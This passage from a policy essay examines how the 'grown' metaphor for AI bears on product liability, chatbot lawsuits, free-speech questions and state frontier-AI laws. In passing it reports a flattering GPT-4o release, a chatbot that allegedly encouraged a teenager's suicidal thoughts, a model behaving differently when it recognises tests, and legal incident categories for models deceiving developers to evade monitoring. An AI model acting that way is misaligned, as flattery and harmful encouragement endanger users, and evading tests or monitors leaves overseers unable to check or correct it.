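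The defence would have been more plausible for emergent misalignment before researchers reported it in 2025. But the directive also takes account of knowledge gained while the manufacturer still controls the product, including any time when it can update the product. So a developer that runs its own chatbot probably can't argue for long that a risk was unknown at launch.

Individual countries can limit the defence. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A company that sells a genetically modified crop is therefore liable for a defect in it even if nobody could have discovered the defect. This is probably the closest legal parallel to a trained model, because people deliberately alter the organism and then let it grow in ways they can't fully predict. German lawmakers responded to that unpredictability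 by removing the defence, but they haven't done the same for AI.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October. But Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published a week after the German act, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished.

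In August, Reed Smith found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government still hadn't put a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported the same day that Ireland hadn't published a draft. Britain has left the EU and, except in Northern Ireland, is keeping its version of the 1985 rules for now, though its Law Commission is reviewing them.

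The result of a case like Anna's could also depend on where she lives. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that are keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects, including Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Finland has never allowed it, and its draft law doesn't either. A developer could therefore avoid liability for an undiscoverable defect in Sweden but be held liable for the same defect in Finland.

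Germany's act also helps claimants get past company secrecy. Courts can order evidence from suppliers and other outsiders as well as from the developer. An independent expert can examine sensitive material such as training data, which at first only the other side's lawyers can see. Anna might find out what the developer trained the model on and whether anyone tested it on questions about medicines, though the weights would be no easier to understand.

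### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has banned one version of the growth excuse. Since January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Legislators passed the rule as Assembly Bill 316, with a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). Supporters included trade unions, and opponents included the trade group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

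The law firm Baker Botts says that some AI developers have tried this defence. A well-known attempt came from a deployer, Air Canada. Its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after his flight. When Moffatt asked for the money, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal called this a remarkable submission and made the airline pay.

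The defence makes little sense even without a statute. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a person, so a court can't make one pay. They also explain why the AI system's part in causing a harm doesn't cancel the developer's. Under the test they recommend, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the result. In Anna's case, the set includes the chatbot's answer, her decision to trust it and the developer's decision to release the model. Without the release, the other conditions wouldn't have been enough to harm her.

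In California, then, Anna's developer can't use "grown" to argue that the model caused the harm by itself. But the Civil Code expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer, that Anna ignored a warning or that somebody else had tampered with the chatbot. So a developer can still use "grown" to mean that the company couldn't have known, which was always the more useful argument in a negligence case.

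The statute defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system". A lawyer could not take a language model outside this definition by arguing that it is grown rather than engineered, because it is still machine-based.

### What companies have argued in court

The best-known American lawsuits about chatbots concern young people who killed themselves after long conversations with one. Character Technologies and OpenAI, the defendants in two of these lawsuits, didn't base their main defences on the idea that AI is grown.

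In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on its app. The company argued that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech and that the app wasn't a product under product liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

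In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. They blame OpenAI's decisions, including what they describe as rushed safety testing of GPT-4o. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI said that to the extent anything had "caused" Adam's death, it was his misuse or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that its terms forbid people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, that Adam had been at risk before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

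OpenAI argued here that the way the product was used, rather than the model's behaviour, was unforeseeable. A company's lawyers would prefer this argument because if they said nobody could have foreseen the model's behaviour, they would be telling the jury that the company gave teenagers a product it couldn't predict. Calling the use unforeseeable avoids criticising the product. But it is hard to call it unforeseeable that some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will be teenagers in distress.

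### Whose speech is it?

The argument about speech puts developers in an awkward position. American law strongly protects speech, even when it leads to injury. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* against two people who had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Anna's developer would want the same protection.

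But if the chatbot's answer is speech, somebody has to be speaking. The developer could claim the answer as its own, but then the developer told Anna to take a dangerous dose. The mushroom publisher had no duty to check a book that other people wrote, but it might have had one if it had written the advice itself. Or the developer could say that nobody wrote the answer because the model is grown, which makes it harder to see whose freedom of speech a court would be protecting. Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a 2024 case about social media, suggesting that if a platform lets an AI decide which posts are hateful, the decisions may be too remote from human choice to get full constitutional protection.

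Another American law, Section 230, creates a similar problem. It protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, but not for material that the website helped to create or develop. OpenAI raised Section 230 in the Raine case. To use it for the answer Anna received, a developer would have to argue that the answer came from someone else. Anna only asked a question, and the people who wrote the training text didn't write the answer either. Saying that the model grew the answer doesn't identify another author, and a court may well think that a company that trains a model helps to develop what the model writes.

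Developers have two possible defenses. One relies on the audience's rights instead of the speaker's. Americans have a right to receive information, and Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words regardless of who or what produced them. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but it still had to persuade her that the words were speech.

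The other is to claim authorship of the rules but not of each answer. A developer that publishes a constitution for its model, as Anthropic does, can say that the document expresses its views and that training shaped the model to reflect them. This is probably the most accurate description of what developers do. It would protect the developer best if a government tried to dictate a model's opinions. It would help less against Anna, because she isn't objecting to the developer's opinions. If the ruling in *Garcia* is a guide, she should argue that the developer sold an app with no check on medical doses, and say as little as possible about the sentence the chatbot wrote.

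## What the growth metaphor supports in arguments over regulation

Many people who disagree about how to regulate AI share the premise that nobody fully understands what developers have grown. Some conclude that the law shouldn't demand explanations nobody can give. Others want a regulator to test and license each model before release, or want companies to stop building more powerful models. Still others want companies to disclose the decisions they do understand.

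The premise doesn't establish any of these conclusions by itself. Each needs a further premise, which is usually the more doubtful one.

### Four conclusions from one premise

Amodei has used developers' ignorance to argue against holding them to account for particular answers. In October 2025, when critics were accusing Anthropic's models of political bias, he replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that models learn from their training data "in ways that are not yet well-understood" and that developers are "never fully in control of their outputs". Anyone could therefore, he argued, pick out answers that made a model look slanted. He has also objected to detailed rules. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said that "all these precise tests" in an earlier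 California safety bill, which the governor vetoed, would have been too rigid and soon out of date.

This argument assumes that the law would require something developers can't do, or something that would soon be useless. A duty to explain why a model gave one slanted answer would fit that description. But a developer can ask its model a thousand pairs of questions that differ only in the party of the politician they mention, and count how often the answers differ in tone. Anthropic itself measures political bias, and Amodei cited its results in the same statement. So a law could require developers to measure bias even if they can't explain individual answers.

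The case for licensing depends on how good the tests are. In August 2026 David Sacks, who had left his White House post, attacked the idea as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and said China wouldn't accept the same constraints. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

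People who want licences have to assume that tests can identify dangerous models reliably enough to justify the delay. A driving examiner can pass a learner without knowing how her brain works, because examiners have seen thousands of learners and know what bad driving looks like. If Amodei is right that nobody knows what a model can do until a million people have used it, an AI examiner would know much less about what to look for. A licence could still be worthwhile if the tests caught some of the worst dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and if the regulator could withdraw the licence later.

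Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop, which requires the strongest premise. They think a single failure with a powerful enough AI could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Without that premise, ignorance about AI would be a reason for trials and small releases. Even someone who accepts the premise has to ask whether governments could enforce a halt everywhere.

The Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone argues for disclosure in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*. He distinguishes systems too complex for anyone to explain fully, systems that experts could explain but the people affected can't follow, and systems that their owners keep secret. Even for the first kind, he says, engineers can describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it is wrong.

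His example is nH Predict, a program that the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers set a target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of its predictions, and the company's refusals to pay for such care more than doubled. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appeals succeeded, but fewer than one in 500 patients appealed, so almost all the refusals stood. The patients who appealed probably had the strongest cases, so we can't conclude that nine-tenths of the other refusals were wrong too. Still, the figures would have given a regulator good reason to investigate, and UnitedHealth could have reported them without explaining any of the program's predictions.

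Disclosure helps only if the disclosed decisions affect the harm and somebody acts on what they learn. Both conditions are plausible for nH Predict, which performed one task and had a fairly clear measure of error. A chatbot's error rate is harder to state, because people ask it about all kinds of things. The system prompt and the other choices Salvaggio wants companies to publish would at least be easy to list.

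Clark reached a similar conclusion in a speech that made the much more dramatic claim that AI systems are creatures. He advised people anxious about AI to make companies disclose more. "Force us to share economic data," he said, and he added that people worried about misaligned systems should force companies to publish details about those too.

### Sacks's accusation and the opposite fear

A day after Clark published the speech, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it supervises. By Kahn's account, Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that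 only Anthropic could easily follow.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied at greater length a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

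The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, at least for that law, but a weaker answer to the wider charge, because a company can also gain from a rule that requires nothing new of it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The law would therefore change little at Anthropic, while a large rival that published less would have more work to do. However, we would also expect Anthropic to endorse the bill if it sincerely thought its practices were good and wanted everyone to adopt them.

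Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei answered on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He conceded that big chains probably find those rules easier to follow, but said there is still plenty of competition.

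Critics of the growth metaphor fear instead that it will prevent regulation by making AI seem beyond legal control. Early terms for the internet offer a precedent. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has observed that "World Wide Web" suggests a structure that arose organically and is presumably beyond regulation, whereas "Information Superhighway" suggests publicly funded infrastructure that a government would naturally regulate.

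Both fears could be right if they concern different rules. Suppose a developer tells lawmakers that it is growing something dangerous and asks them to make every large company publish a safety plan, as the developer already does. When the same lawmakers propose fining companies for their models' harmful answers, the developer says that nobody can control what grows. The resulting law would require a lot of paperwork and impose few penalties. Amodei's views look a little like this, since he supports publication requirements and opposes precise tests, but he also told KQED that SB 53 could go further.

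The two fears can't both be true of the same rule, though. If talk of growth leads to strict licensing, it hasn't prevented regulation. Asking which rules a speaker supports, and who would bear the cost, is therefore more useful than asking whether the speaker describes AI as "grown".

### How a comparison suggests a rule

Growth is one of many metaphors for AI. In 2023 Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, listed 55 of them in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, along with what each one leads policymakers to notice. If they think of AI as a product, they turn to product safety rules. Calling it a "black box" draws their attention to the limits of explanation and the loss of control, but can hide the human decisions behind a system. Calling it an "organism" suggests studying how a system behaves and develops, as biologists study animals. Maas lists the question of halting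 progress under AI as a driver of catastrophic risk, which fits the point that ignorance alone doesn't justify a halt.

Speakers can also change comparisons when one has an awkward implication. Amodei had said that exporting advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The journalist Derek Thompson then asked Clark why, if that was so, private companies should be allowed to build AI, since American law doesn't let them build nuclear weapons. Clark answered that AI is like everything, or like a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at the same time. This describes a language model more fairly than the weapons comparison does, because a model can help with many things. It also avoids the conclusion that Anthropic shouldn't be a private company.

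Maas warns that treating AI as a product can lead lawmakers to overlook risks during development. For example, the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during tests, so a rule that applied only to finished products on sale might not have covered them. The growth metaphor is better here because people who think of a model as growing are more likely to ask what it might do before anyone sells it.

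Lawmakers don't have to write any of these comparisons into a statute. Whichever one they have in mind, they can follow Brookings' advice to name the people who build and deploy a system.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Medicines are probably the most useful comparison for regulating something that nobody fully understands. Regulators approved modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, without knowing how it works. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) quotes its leaflet in *Intellectual Debt*: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, although the pharmacologist John Vane had found a central part of it in 1971.

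Zittrain calls it "intellectual debt" when people use an answer before anyone can explain it. Such debt can be well worth taking on. Only a pedant, he says, would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He thinks machine learning spreads this practice from drug discovery to almost every other subject.

Drug regulators rely partly on trials, which can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why. Researchers give the drug to some patients and a dummy pill or an existing treatment to others, then compare the groups. But trials can miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people still has about a 5 per cent chance of finding no cases (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05). If ten million people then took the drug, about 10,000 of them would suffer liver failure. Regulators therefore also collect reports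 of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and can have it withdrawn.

A developer can use the same arithmetic on a chatbot's answers about painkillers. If pharmacists find no dangerous answers among 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, so the developer needs to watch for complaints after release. The calculation holds only if the test questions resemble those that users will ask, which is hard to arrange for a product that answers questions on any subject. A drug trial has a much narrower purpose, such as finding out whether patients stay awake.

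Zittrain describes two further problems that are worse for AI than for drugs. One is that people can attack a system whose gaps nobody understands. Researchers altered a picture of a panda so that an image-recognition system took it for a gibbon, and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology painted a model turtle so that Google's system took it for a rifle from every angle. Many people also try to make chatbots misbehave, while drugs face no comparable attacks.

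The other problem is that systems affect one another. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a used copy of a book about fly genetics on Amazon for just over $1.7 million. One seller kept its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, and the rival set its own at about 127 per cent of the first seller's, so each round of changes raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent. At that rate, 44 rounds would take a $50 book past $1.7 million. Each pricing rule was simple and made sense on its own. Drugs also interact, and a doctor can usually find out what else a patient takes, but nobody has a list of all the AI systems that a model might deal with.

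A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Clark told his audience that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed more signs of "situational awareness" than earlier models, and sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. He doesn't think it matters for policy whether this is real awareness or an imitation of a person. In drug trials, the patients can react to being in a test, so researchers don't tell them who got the placebo. Hiding a test from a model is harder if the model has learned to recognise tests.

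In one respect, AI is easier to regulate than medicine. A recalled pill may stay in someone's bathroom cabinet for years, but OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. Once a company has published a model's weights, however, people can copy them, which makes a recall even less practical than it is for pills.

Zittrain wants society to keep a "balance sheet" of where it relies on answers that nobody can explain, so that researchers can work on the most important ones first. He worries about AI that gives health advice, but not about AI that invents pizza recipes. He also suggests that once enough people use a system, its owner should have to deposit the hidden data and algorithms where academics could study them.

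### What the laws require

Lawmakers have mostly followed medicine in not requiring explanations, but they have been slower to require approval. These were the main laws on the most capable models in December 2026.

| Law | Status | What developers must produce | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025 | Technical documents and a summary of training data, plus safety tests for the most powerful models | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
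| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, reports on new models and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus registration | Incident reports within 72 hours, and state review of frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | Similar to California | Independent audits of compliance |

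None of these laws requires a developer to explain how a model's weights produce an answer. The EU act perhaps comes closest, because its list of technical documents includes the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". "Parameters" can mean weights, but "as applicable" allows a developer to say that nobody knows what most of them do. The rest of the list covers decisions that people made. CalMatters notes that another California law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data.

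SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Among other things, they must describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This avoids the fixed tests that Amodei disliked, but it also lets developers choose what to promise, and a developer that promises little can comply easily.

The developer can also black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. An investigator might see the full version later, but that is much less access than Zittrain proposed for academics.

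New York's law is closer to licensing. From January, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate one of the most capable models in the state, and it must renew the statement every two years, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*. But filing only registers the company, which doesn't have to pass a test or get approval to do it.

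Like California, New York requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that New York's summaries are due every three months. This requirement partly addresses the gap that Maas identified in product rules. A company has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

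The law defines these incidents by what happened, so a company can report one without knowing the cause. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. It also lists a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. A company that said its model had grown this behavior by itself would still have to report the incident.

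Illinois adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without understanding the model, just as an accountant can audit a drug company without knowing chemistry. But a compliance audit can't show that the promised tests were the right ones. If OpenAI had promised only the tests it ran on GPT-4o in April 2025, it would have passed the audit and still released the flattering version.

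The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day, so it took in $3 million in less than an hour. Bad publicity, or losing the right to operate in New York, would probably worry the company more.

The growth metaphor could still help a developer argue that nobody could have foreseen how its model would turn out, which matters because two state laws refer to "foreseeable" risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records the California legislature's statement that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and New York State Senate documents show the same phrase in the RAISE Act. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one that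 could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The developer's argument would be hard to make about any danger described in its own framework or in a prospectus.

That definition also leaves out most everyday harms, such as bad advice about painkillers given to one customer. Other laws deal with some of these by restricting what a chatbot may do. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a law that, from June 2027, limits manipulative or flattering replies to minors. A rule like this seems to depend little on whether anyone intended the flattery, which OpenAI has already caused by accident.

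Congress could still change this for American companies. By the end of November 2026 no federal statute had overridden the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), though President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. The original version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main things the California, New York and Illinois laws require.

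Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive. The industry still wants a single standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that differing state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, arguing that new risks might appear before states could respond (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).
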